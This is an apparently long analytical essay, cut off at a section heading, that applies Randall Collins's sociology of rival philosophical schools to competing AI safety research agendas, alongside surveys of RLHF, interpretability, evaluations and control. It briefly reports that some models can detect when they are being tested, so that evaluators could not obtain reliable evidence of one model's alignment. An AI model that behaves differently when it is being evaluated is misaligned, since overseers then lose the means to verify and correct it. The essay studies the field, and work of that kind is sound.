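# How rival research agendas in AI safety form, split and compete for attention

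## What a research agenda in AI safety is

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Most people in the field worry that AI far more capable than today's might pursue ends that nobody intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. They agree much less on what to study. Some prove theorems about idealized agents. Others analyze neural networks to find out what they compute, write tests for dangerous abilities, or train commercial chatbots to behave better. Many in each group think other groups' work is misdirected.

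*PSA*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field argues in public, set off a typical quarrel by claiming that most people in AI safety do not work on making superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions. The few exceptions it listed included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a research bet by Paul Christiano, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. One commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred people". Another asked why any contact with current models seemed to disqualify a researcher. The dispute was over whether making today's models more honest, or learning how they go wrong, is progress on aligning much stronger ones.

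Other critics have been harsher. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, likened most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argued that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to speed up the technology they feared. The leader of one of Anthropic's alignment teams replied that Ngo had healthy science backwards.

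Little of this happens because researchers don't know one another's opinions. In an earlier survey, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers accurately predicted how promising their colleagues as a group would find various technical directions, though they doubted that the field was on track. (EA is effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has given the field money and recruits.) They may know less about the work itself, such as which directions somebody has already tried and dropped. The 2023 index *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* opened with the complaint that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why".

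The AI safety community shares a worry but has split into groups that still disagree, though they know roughly where they differ. The sociologist Randall Collins, the best-known theorist of such splits, holds that intellectual schools form by opposing one another and that only a handful can hold a community's attention at once. Researchers can test his claim on AI safety because the field is young and has held enough of its debates in public.

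### Safety, alignment and agendas

AI safety research has no official definition, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, had to write its own. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, gives a workable one: technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". The word "unintended" excludes misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers, because the criminal intends the harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a wider scope that includes misuse and the hardening of society against it.

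Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with what a system aims at and how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues define it as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This remark obscures a distinction David Krueger draws in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* between intent alignment, where the AI behaves as its user intends, and value alignment, where it acts in accordance with the user's values. A translation app needs only intent alignment, but an agent that runs a company unsupervised may need value alignment, which Krueger expects to be much harder. He also treats finding out whether an attempt at alignment has worked as a separate problem, which he calls assurance.

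Two researchers can therefore both report progress on alignment but mean different things by the word. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. One of its measures is compliance with a written specification, which is closer to intent alignment than to value alignment. The labels also signal which group a researcher belongs to. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

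A research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers and often several organizations. The Arb Research team requires only one of three things to hold an agenda together: similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about its leaders and collaborators. For example, researchers who try to decompose networks into readable parts share a method, while those who want machines to learn human preferences share an aim and use whatever mathematics suits it. ARC's programme is a single agenda largely because one person conceived it and others joined him.

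This loose criterion covers very different kinds of work, from a close-knit team with a name, a leader and a style of paper to the everyday adjustment of models after their initial training. The 2025 review calls the latter iterative alignment and roughly estimates that it occupies more than 500 full-time staff. Few of the people doing it would call it an agenda, though it may shape more deployed systems than all the named programmes combined. Because nobody leads it or speaks for it against rivals, it is easy to overlook in a theory about schools that form by opposition.

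### The agendas that recur

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for an idealized agent to have a goal, make a decision, or form a concept. Its researchers want to clarify these ideas before anyone has to align a superintelligence, and much of their work assumes nothing about how current AI systems function.

Value learning starts from the problem that what people want is hard to write down. Researchers have the machine infer its goal from what people do, instead of giving it a fixed one. In an assistance game, a version associated with Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the machine acts as a helper that is uncertain about its user's preferences and has an incentive to learn them.

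Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Christiano coined the name, and the best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Krueger illustrates what such techniques changed with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could already translate if a user primed it cleverly but did not follow plain instructions.

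RLHF works only to the extent that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot check without help. Ngo traces it to three proposals circulating around 2018. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The hope is that a true claim is easier to argue for than a false one.

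Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers break a trained model into interacting parts and describe what each part computes. They then alter the parts to check whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts.

Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave, especially where this could be dangerous, such as finding security holes in software or helping to make a biological weapon. They measure a danger without removing it, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an evaluation group, which concluded for this reason that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

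Control is the position that developers should plan for AI that may be misaligned and still try to get useful work from it safely. Policy documents use the word more loosely, to cover any monitoring of a finished system or intervention in it.

The boundaries between these agendas are blurry and disputed. One commenter on *PSA* asked why debate counted as alignment work when other prosaic techniques did not, arguing that debate is only a way of generating rewards for training. The agendas also address different problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* matches 24 agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify and six to corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI to accept correction or shutdown. Some of the apparent disagreement over methods is disagreement over which of these problems will prove dangerous.

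### From institutes to company teams

The field's first organizations were small institutes. The one that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history based on a table of 323 dated events, lists no events before 2013 other than the founding of organizations. That year, MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, and agent foundations began.

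In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter on AI. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy entered the field at about the same time and soon dominated its funding. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic found a marked rise in published research from 2015 on. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and others published the paper that RLHF descends from.

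AI safety research then moved into companies because of large language models. Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing their "Circuits" articles on interpretability in 2020. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which later developed the AI control agenda, started the same year. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in 2023.

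Several older organizations and teams have since closed, changed focus or changed their names. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. A month later OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it, and in the same year MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. In 2025 both government institutes dropped "Safety" from their names, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. But new groups were appearing faster than old ones closed. The *Genealogy* lists 24 organizations founded in 2024, more than in any other year. By 2026 the work had spread across company teams, government institutes and nonprofits such as Redwood, ARC and the evaluation group METR. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind alone has separate teams for oversight, interpretability and the assessment of frontier risks.

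### Four kinds of competition

Research agendas compete for readers, recruits, money and influence on the companies that build AI, even when nobody intends them to. An agenda that succeeds in one of these contests may not succeed in the others.

Researchers compete for readers whenever their peers decide whose work to read, cite and answer, and this competition rewards what others can see. A member of ACS, a Prague group that studies systems of many interacting agents, made this point in a reply to Ngo, writing that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, kept quiet about them, and got almost no credit for its restraint.

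An agenda needs recruits to outlast its founders. Wentworth tells a story of two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice takes up a deep problem, how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes after some months that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, soon gets small results, and stays. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth grants that the tractable problems could be the right ones, and he offers the story as a model, without data on who stays or leaves. Some recruiting is more deliberate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a change of direction by a group of interpretability researchers, included a call for others to join them.

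Like Bob's supervisors, funders can see outputs more easily than importance. Even so, the funding an agenda receives does not always match the attention it gets. The *Genealogy* estimates that interpretability receives about 37 times as much attention, measured by papers, as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. The gap is less surprising given that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, whose salaries do not appear in a list of grants.

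Of the things research agendas compete for, influence on AI developers divides the field most. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. He consults two serious thinkers and adopts the views of the one whose theory can be stretched to allow racing. On this account, companies select agendas for convenience. Ngo similarly reads the history of RLHF as alignment research that turned into product development. The Anthropic team leader who answered Ngo draws nearly the opposite lesson from practical use, which he considers a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones. On his view, a developer's adoption of an agenda is evidence of its merit, whereas on Wentworth's it is mainly evidence that the agenda fits the developer's plans. Adoption alone cannot show which view is right.

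The four prizes also differ in how scarce they are. As the field grows, every agenda can gain people and money at once. But each researcher's reading time doesn't grow with the field, so agendas most clearly take from one another when they compete for readers. This is the competition that Collins's theory describes.

### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence about these contests has its own weakness. Field maps depend on their compilers' judgement, and the 2025 review's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. Founding documents come from people with a side to defend, and the history of a single agenda may not be typical. Counts of papers and grants depend on what people chose to collect. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations falls from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but conference papers leave out the forum posts where much of that work appears. Co-authorship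 networks depend on which papers are included. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of AI safety and AI ethics, added safety papers from a list of 35 labs that its researchers had picked themselves. Interviews such as those in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) can reveal motives, but a small panel can easily mislead. CaML's 2026 poll, *What is the alignment community thinking?*, surveyed 14 researchers, and a reader pointed out that about five of them seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience.

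## Collins's theory: schools form by opposition and only a few survive

Collins set out his theory in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), which compares philosophers in ancient Greece, China, India, Japan, the Islamic world, medieval Christendom and modern Europe. He wanted to know why new ideas arrive in clusters and why so few last. Philosophers depend on one another's attention, which is always scarce, and he argues that competition for it shapes both what they say and whose pupils carry on.

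### Gatherings, teachers and rivals

The smallest unit in the theory is a gathering, such as a seminar or an argument among friends. Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, lists four conditions that Collins sets for a gathering to have much effect. At least two people must be physically together, some barrier must separate them from outsiders, they must focus on the same thing and know that they do, and they must share a mood. Attention and mood then reinforce each other, as when people concentrating on the same argument grow more excited and so concentrate harder. Collins calls this an interaction ritual and takes the idea from the earlier sociologists Émile Durkheim and Erving Goffman.

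People leave a successful gathering feeling that they belong to a group and that its ideas are worth defending. They also leave with what Collins calls emotional energy, a lasting confidence and readiness to act. Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, describes how this energy builds on itself. Thinkers who find an audience become sure that their ideas matter and work very hard, which wins them a larger audience. Those whom their peers ignore lose heart and drop out, even if they began with the same talent and teachers.

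Gatherings link up over time into chains of teachers and pupils, and sideways into circles of friends and opponents. Lundberg reproduces Collins's averages for Greek philosophers between 600 BC and AD 600:

| Rank given by Collins | Dominant | Major | Secondary | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of philosophers | 8 | 20 | 68 | 237 |
| Average ties to predecessors and contemporaries | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
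| Average ties to disciples | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The more important philosophers were also more likely to have ties to other important philosophers. Of the 28 in the top two ranks, 18 had ties to others in those ranks, compared with 33 of the 68 secondary philosophers.

Collins reads these figures as evidence that good connections produce great philosophers. For this to be true, the connections must come before the greatness. Ties to disciples cannot show that order, because fame attracts pupils. Ties to teachers are better evidence, since most people meet their teachers before they become famous. But ancient writers presumably recorded Plato's acquaintances more fully than those of a minor Pythagorean, which would produce a similar pattern. The averages fit Collins's account but do not establish it, and later researchers have tested his network claims with better statistics.

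According to Collins, a pupil gains most from a famous teacher by being where the arguments are happening. There the pupil learns which questions are opening up and acquires the ambition to answer them. The teacher's ideas are less useful, because a pupil who only repeats them will never have an independent reputation. Ambitious pupils of eminent teachers therefore have the most to gain from breaking with them.

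Opponents often have a common background. Collins explains that to take a position against somebody, a philosopher has to know early and in detail what the other side is about to say. In the 1930s the logical positivists, who wanted philosophy to be as rigorous as science, and the existentialists, who wanted it to describe human existence, each regarded the other's work as a model of how not to think. Yet Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, and Martin Heidegger, the leading existentialist, came from the same network of teachers and shared one of them, Heinrich Rickert.

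### Why at least three, and why about six

Members of an intellectual community can give only limited attention to one another's positions. Collins calls this limited attention an attention space, and every discipline or specialty has its own. A thinker gains a place in it mainly by giving others something to argue about, so people who merely settle a question tend to rank below those who open a new one.

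Collins claims that the attention space of a community that argues can hold about three to six schools at a time that last more than one or two generations. He calls this the law of small numbers. The lower limit is three because a claim worth disputing leads someone to deny it, and their dispute invites a third party to reject both positions or mediate. Collins applies this limit only to creative periods, since a single school can dominate for a long time in periods he regards as stagnant. Even in creative periods, the limit is a tendency more than a rule, since he allows that great thinkers sometimes come in pairs.

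The upper limit is harder to explain. Lundberg attributes it to recruitment. A school needs allies to spread its ideas and pupils to inherit them, and when there are six schools or fewer, each can find both and still remain distinct. When there are more, some attract no pupils and die out in the next generation. Crowding also encourages skeptics, who attack all the positions at once, and synthesizers, who combine several into one, and both reduce the number of positions.

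*The Law of Small Numbers* (2007), a blog post on Collins's book, guesses that people stop at six or so because they cannot keep track of more positions opposed to their own and treat the smaller sects as variations on the larger ones. A 1999 reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly thought that a philosopher busy with his own ideas could manage only two or three others. Bertrand Russell argued against the idealists of his youth and later Henri Bergson and the pragmatists, but showed no awareness of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology.

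The law's limit of six schools assumes that most members of a community follow the same debate and therefore neglect the same outsiders. Limits on individual readers are not enough, because if Russell followed three rivals and a colleague followed three different ones, together they would keep more schools in view than either could alone. The assumption is plausible for philosophers in one city, such as Athens, but less plausible for a large field whose members read different journals and websites.

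Collins counts a generation as about 33 years, so his law concerns schools that outlast a period of roughly 33 to 66 years. A dozen positions may flourish in a single decade without contradicting it, provided that several then fail to find successors. The oldest AI safety institute dates from 2000, so the whole field is younger than one of Collins's generations, and nobody can yet test the law by counting AI safety agendas. Using a shorter generation, such as the time a new researcher takes to train others, would create a new hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

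### How jobs and money divide the winners

Intellectual life depends on the jobs, grants, institutions and publishing outlets that let people spend their time on it. Collins holds that the great changes in philosophy come when this material base shifts, and he distinguishes three levels of cause. Economic and political events change the organizations that support thinkers, such as monasteries, courts, universities and publishers. These changes alter who can make a living by arguing, and the thinkers then rearrange themselves in the attention space.

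Collins thus disagrees with the Marxist view that ideas express the interests of whoever pays for them. Funders and institutions may decide that there will be professors of philosophy, but in his account what the professors teach depends mostly on rivalry among them.

When a new base appears, the group that exploits it usually splits. The newcomers drive out the schools that depended on the old base, then have a whole attention space to divide among themselves. Their new schools replace the old ones, so the total stays within the rough limit set by the law of small numbers, which money doesn't raise. Each ambitious member can do better as the leader of a new position than as a follower in the old alliance. Jean-Paul Sartre's circle of existentialists took over the centre of French intellectual life at the end of the Second World War, and Sartre, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Albert Camus soon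 fell out bitterly. They quarrelled about politics, but Collins thinks they also needed to differ to have separate reputations.

Groups that are losing their base do the opposite and merge, a pattern Collins summarizes as "strong positions split, weak positions unite". The followers of Thomas Aquinas and those of Duns Scotus had been rivals for centuries when, in the early 1600s, thinkers outside the universities began to push both aside. Francisco Suárez then combined the two traditions in the last great system of medieval-style philosophy. Collins finds similar late syntheses among the pagan philosophers of the Roman Empire as Christianity gained power, and among Indian Buddhists as their monastic universities declined.

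In a third case, several schools each have secure support and little changes. For centuries, the Platonists, Aristotelians, Stoics and Epicureans in the Greek world owned property, recruited pupils and repeated their traditional criticisms of one another. Collins concludes that well-funded schools can survive any amount of criticism. They disappear when they lose their support, often all together. On this view, a school's long survival shows that someone has kept funding it, but is weak evidence that it has answered its critics well.

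### The German Idealists and their university

Collins's best example of splitting comes from Germany around 1800. In the 1780s Immanuel Kant had argued that people know objects only as they appear, never as they are in themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *German Idealism*, Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Friedrich Schelling and G. W. F. Hegel made this modest doctrine much more radical by holding that a thing in itself, beyond all consciousness, is a contradiction in terms.

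They did so while German academics were creating the modern research university, in which professors could claim a post on the strength of original work. The Idealists led this reform, and their philosophy suited it. If the world is the unfolding of ideas and of a free spirit, then people who freely produce new ideas are doing something important, and a university has good reason to employ them. The sociologist Steve Fuller (2000), in *Social Epistemology*, points out the division of labour in Collins's account, in which Fichte was the organizer. Fichte gave philosophy a purpose as the bulwark of the university system and made Kant, his teacher, the thinker everybody else had to discuss.

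The reformers were a close group. Several belonged to the circle around Goethe at Weimar and Jena, and Schelling and Hegel had been schoolmates. But the new posts and students could support more than one kind of idealist, and the group soon split into camps around Fichte, Schelling, Hegel, the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher and others. The earlier Idealists had won acclaim in the 1790s, but Hegel's writings became widely known only in the late 1810s, when he was overtaking them. Schelling, once a revolutionary, ended up defending a conservative religious idealism against Hegel.

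The university reform explains the timing of the idealist movement better than its content. It shows why several idealists could have careers at once and why none of them wanted to be merely Kant's commentator. To explain why they focused on the thing in itself, one also needs to know that Kant's doctrine had left a real difficulty there. Collins would partly agree, since he expects thinkers to look for unresolved problems in the arguments they inherit, but he claims that such a problem attracts many thinkers only when there are also positions to compete for.

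### Schopenhauer in an empty lecture room

Arthur Schopenhauer had good reason to expect one of those places. Fichte had taught him, the circle at Weimar and Jena had sponsored him, and he had an original doctrine, that the thing in itself is will. But when he lectured at the University of Berlin in 1820, Hegel's lectures there were drawing the crowds, and hardly anyone took notice of Schopenhauer's.

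Collins attributes Schopenhauer's initial failure to timing. Schopenhauer was younger than the other Idealists, and their versions of Idealism had already filled the attention space when he arrived. He attacked Hegel savagely, but readers took his philosophy of the will for another variant of Fichte's. By the 1850s and 1860s, a reaction against Hegel and against Schelling's philosophy of nature had made room for other philosophies. Schopenhauer lived to see his work find an audience, and his followers came to include Richard Wagner and Friedrich Nietzsche.

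The story gives Collins's theory considerable support, because readers in 1820 ignored much the same books that readers admired a generation later. The quality of the ideas alone cannot explain both responses, but a change of taste would explain them about as well as a shortage of places. Perhaps a philosophy of blind will appealed less to optimistic reformers than to their disappointed successors.

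Collins generalizes from Schopenhauer to what he calls the bitterness of the supernumeraries, the people for whom no place is left. He expects it to be worst among thinkers who nearly succeeded, because they are right to believe that the field could have been built on their work. It should peak when a thinker is moving from early to mid-career and has not quite realized what is happening. Karl Marx is his other main case. Marx first scorned the fellow Young Hegelians who had published their systems before him, and later scorned prominent revolutionaries such as Mikhail Bakunin, who held the position he wanted.

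The harshest quarrels should therefore be between schools with similar ideas. In American sociology in the 1970s, a new movement, the ethnomethodologists, claimed to have made all existing work look naive. Their bitterest conflicts were with the symbolic interactionists, the school closest to them, who complained that the ethnomethodologists' claims were absurd and also that symbolic interactionists had made them first. Collins does not accuse such people of insincerity, because someone who has given years to an idea can hardly separate its merit from the recognition it deserves. He admits that testing his hypothesis about disappointed ambition would require comparing many careers, and that scholars rarely write biographies of people who failed.

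### Counting schools in hindsight

Collins's evidence is a set of network diagrams covering 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor philosophers. He ranks them by how many pages they get in standard histories of philosophy. He defends this ranking by arguing that greatness means later people keep discussing a thinker's ideas, so there is no separate fact about how good a forgotten thinker was.

The New York Review of Books reviewer found most of Collins's rankings reasonable but some odd. Collins lists only four English-speaking stars between 1850 and 1950, and he includes Herbert Spencer, whom experts never took seriously, but not G. E. Moore. Collins also holds that every generation has two stars, and the reviewer thought he had promoted some obscure Greeks to meet that number, including Anaximander, whose surviving writings amount to one sentence.

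Collins's reliance on later histories is a bigger problem than a few strange rankings. He counts the schools that had a lasting influence, using books whose authors had to fit the past into a manageable number of chapters, so the small number he finds could be a product of the textbooks. If people treat small sects as variations on large ones, as the blog post suggests, historians would do the same. They would then report three to six schools for almost any period, however many distinct positions its philosophers had defended.

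Counting survivors makes the law hard to refute, but not impossible. Collins would be wrong about a period if historians agreed that it had ten schools with pupils in each of three generations. Counting survivors also leaves the law's most interesting claim untested, that schools vanish because there are too many. A better test would start at a particular date, list every school by a rule chosen in advance, and follow them all to see which found recruits.

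The choice of rule would matter a great deal, as German Idealism shows. If it was one school, Schopenhauer faced few rivals in 1820 and the law cannot explain why there was no room for him. If Kant, Fichte, Schelling, Schleiermacher and Hegel each had a school, the Idealists alone had five, and adding just two of their opponents breaks the limit of six. Collins needs the narrow definition to explain Schopenhauer and may need the broad one to keep the total down. The New York Review of Books reviewer similarly suspected that the number six came from traditional lists of six classical schools in Indian and Chinese philosophy. In modern Western philosophy he usually counted no more than three, at least within one country or language. He nonetheless thought both limits well drawn.

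Specialization gives defenders of Collins's theory another way to explain away counterexamples. Collins observes that academics reduce conflict by dividing into specialties, each with its own attention space and its own law of small numbers. This is a sensible description of universities, but it means that a defender faced with twenty surviving schools can always reply that they belong to four specialties. A fair test of the law therefore has to define the boundaries of the community before counting its schools, preferably by checking who reads and answers whom.

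Lundberg also complains that Collins attributes competition for attention to a largely unconscious desire for emotional energy, yet never examines how philosophers behaved in an actual seminar or quarrel. Collins makes no systematic use of letters or diaries, although he acknowledges that plenty survive from the eighteenth century onward. Instead, he infers the energy from the competition it is supposed to explain. Other theories also predict competition, so its existence does not favour his. Goodman (2001), in *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies Says about Sociological Theory*, likewise valued the account of conflict between schools more than the account of encounters between people. Collins could be right that schools are few and split when they prosper, even if emotional energy is not the reason.

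### Fuller, Bourdieu and the missing ideas

Fuller objects to what Collins counts as philosophy. In a second essay, *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy* (2000), he points out that Collins relies mainly on histories written by professional philosophers in the twentieth century, when they were still arguing about where philosophy ended and other subjects began. A sociologist who relies on these histories will reproduce the profession's flattering view of itself, in which logic, metaphysics and the theory of knowledge drive progress, while ethics, politics and law are mere applications. Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote about the practice of politics, is hardly mentioned.

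Fuller thinks this may be backwards. Philosophers sometimes argued about knowledge and reality as a safe way to argue about how to live, because saying openly what they meant could have put them in danger. In his view, much of the recent thinking about right conduct has also come from outside philosophy departments, from doctors, lawyers and engineers who had particular cases to settle.

Collins can reply that he set out to explain a specialist community, and that its members' judgements of one another are the right evidence for that. This is fair, but it means his results hold only for people whom the insiders recognize, and the insiders may benefit from recognizing some people and not others. The same caution applies to any map of a field drawn by its own members.

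Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist whose theory is the main alternative, agrees with Collins that one cannot infer a philosophy directly from its author's social class. He argues that a "field", a competitive arena with its own stakes and rules, stands between society and the text. But he thinks outside politics enters the field in disguised form. His chief example is Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). According to Bourdieu, Heidegger opposed rival philosophers much as the conservative revolutionaries of 1920s Germany opposed liberals and socialists. In Bourdieu's reading, Heidegger's distinction between authentic and inauthentic existence corresponds to their contrast between an elite and the masses, in language that only philosophers would accept as philosophy.

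Collins and Bourdieu also disagree about who starts intellectual revolts. Bourdieu thinks the rebels are poorly placed newcomers who attack an orthodoxy in order to get in, while Collins thinks they are well-connected pupils of the previous elite. They differ too on which ideas a thinker can use. For Collins, philosophers are free in principle to combine any ideas that will win attention, but Bourdieu argues that thinkers avoid some ideas from the start because using them would signal membership of an enemy camp.

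Lundberg judges Bourdieu's model the more powerful, largely because it leaves the influence of politics open for investigation. He notes that Collins could reply that political slogans shape second-rate work written to please laymen, while creative philosophers write for their peers. Heidegger is an awkward case for that reply, since he was plainly first-rate by Collins's measure and later embraced Nazism. Still, Collins's theory can better explain how Heidegger and Carnap emerged from the same teachers. Bourdieu's theory would lead an observer of a new field to ask whether its camps line up with political or commercial loyalties outside it, while Collins's would lead them to ask who had trained with whom and how many positions were already taken.

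Philosophers have a more basic objection to both, which is that they care about being right. The New York Review of Books reviewer compared Collins's book to a comprehensive study of opera by a man deaf from birth. He wrote that Russell and Moore attacked idealism because they thought it was false, not because it was a convenient target. Collins does not deny this, and regards a sincere commitment to truth as part of what holds the intellectual world together. His theory tries to explain which of many sincere people with defensible ideas will be heard. Good arguments may well be among the reasons, but the theory has no way to measure how good an argument is, so it cannot distinguish a school that lost its place because its arguments failed from one that lost it for other reasons.

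Perhaps no single pattern could hold from ancient India to modern Paris. *The Curious Historical Determinism of Randall Collins* (2003) questions the search for universal patterns and recommends interpreting particular cases instead. That advice still allows using Collins's theory as a source of hypotheses about one field, since those hypotheses need not hold throughout history.

### Sciences that settle their arguments

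Collins makes one large exception. From about 1600 some European researchers practised what he calls rapid-discovery science, in which disputes end quickly and nearly everyone accepts the result. He attributes this to a new lineage of research technology rather than to observation or experiment as such, because people had studied nature empirically long before. Researchers modified one instrument to produce the next, and each reliably revealed phenomena that nobody had seen. Mathematical notation developed similarly into a technique for making discoveries.

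A philosopher can build a career on reopening an old question, but a scientist with a new tool of this kind will usually gain more by making the next discovery than by disputing the last one, so scientists come to agree on earlier results as research moves on. Disputes in these fields, among which Collins includes mathematics, are typically about who found something first, and people fight over that only when they already agree that it was worth finding. Collins thinks the social sciences have never had such tools, though he once suggested that artificial intelligence might supply some.

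The law of small numbers still holds to some extent in science. *Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All* (2007), from the same blog, describes science as many brief contests in which a few teams compete to solve a problem, one wins, and they all move on to the next. Researchers push aside whatever does not yield quickly, so the most active problems are those that promise an early solution, not necessarily the most important ones. Wentworth makes nearly the same criticism of AI safety with his drunk under the streetlight. In Collins's terms, the behavior he objects to is partly a normal side effect of rapid discovery.

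The disappearance of an agenda means different things depending on whether alignment research is more like philosophy or a rapid-discovery science. If it resembles philosophy, an agenda that vanishes has probably lost the competition for recruits, and its ideas may be as good as ever. If it resembles a rapid-discovery science, the agenda may have vanished because it succeeded and its methods became ordinary practice that nobody needs to defend. Distinguishing these cases requires checking whether other researchers still use the vanished agenda's tools and results, since a count of surviving schools doesn't show this.

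Alignment may well be partly an experimental science and partly closer to philosophy. Its experimenters have a research technology of sorts in neural networks, which they can copy, alter and retest, and in software built for such experiments. But these tools can bring agreement only about the systems they can be used on. Two researchers may accept every measurement of a current model and still disagree about whether any of the results will apply to a much more capable one, as in the dispute over *PSA*. As long as nobody can experiment on the systems they are worried about, part of the field has to rely on argument, and Collins's theory of philosophers is most likely to apply to that part.

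### Five predictions

The theory yields five predictions that evidence from AI safety could support or weaken.

1. Few positions will last. However many agendas there are at first, only about three to six in one attention space will still have leaders and new followers after a generation or two. A large number today does not contradict this, but a large number that all kept finding successors would.

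2. Rivals will come from shared networks. The leaders of opposing agendas will often have had the same teachers, employers or early collaborators. In a small field nearly everyone has such ties, so the useful comparison is between rivals and other pairs of researchers.

3. A group will split when its support grows. Once jobs and money arrive, former allies will found distinct positions and begin to criticize one another. Growth that only produced larger teams with the same views would count against Collins.

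4. Groups will merge when their support shrinks. Agendas that are losing posts or funding will play down old differences and combine, perhaps in an ambitious synthesis. If they instead closed one by one, still quarrelling, the prediction would fail.

5. Those who are squeezed out will lose recruits and become bitter. The sharpest attacks should come from people with good early connections and serious ideas, and their targets should be the successful rivals closest to them. Equal bitterness among the comfortably established would suggest some other cause.

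## Evidence from other sciences on how schools rise and fall

Modern science leaves better records than the histories of philosophy on which Collins relied. Journals date every paper and list its authors, funders keep files on their grants, and some founders of new fields can still be interviewed. Researchers have used these sources to compare the histories of scientific movements and to measure, across thousands of subjects, what happens when a leading figure dies or when output grows.

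### Movements and the resistance they meet

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), treats new schools as a kind of social movement. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the field. Members know roughly what they want to change, and their success would shift jobs and attention from one group to another. By this definition, the everyday adjustment of commercial models is probably not a movement, even if many people do it, because few of their colleagues resist it. AI safety as a whole may be a movement within AI research, and control may be one within AI safety, so any test for a movement has to specify whose resistance counts.

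Frickel and Gross drew on both successful and failed movements to propose four conditions that help a movement succeed. A movement is more likely to start when people of high standing are unhappy with the main trends in their field. It does better if it can get jobs, grants, prestige and any scarce equipment or data it needs. It also does better if its members can spend time with possible recruits in places such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments. Finally, its members have to present their ideas in a way that fits what others in the field already care about.

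Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog post on the theory, explains why these conditions should matter. A shared grievance makes people ready to join a movement. Such a grievance can arise when new kinds of people enter a field. In the 1960s, for example, women and African-American scholars came into urban studies and found that the accepted theories did not match their experience. A supporter who gains influence in a department or laboratory can win over colleagues there. The right presentation lets people join without changing how they see themselves as scholars.

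Collins would agree that well-placed rebels and meeting places matter, but he thinks opposition wins attention, whereas Frickel and Gross think a movement grows by answering worries people already have. An agenda can do both, for example by attacking a rival's method while claiming to serve the rival's aims. But if its leaders avoid quarrels, Collins would expect the field to overlook it, while Frickel and Gross would expect it to recruit well as long as it addressed a common concern.

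The condition about resources is hard to test in hindsight, because any movement that succeeded evidently had enough of them. A fair test would measure jobs and grants before an agenda took off. Understanding Society objects to the label "general theory" because the four propositions list favourable circumstances but give little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. The post cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's criticism of similar work on political protest. Tilly argued that episodes differ too much for a list of common conditions to explain them, though the same smaller processes recur in many.

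### From a loose network to a specialty

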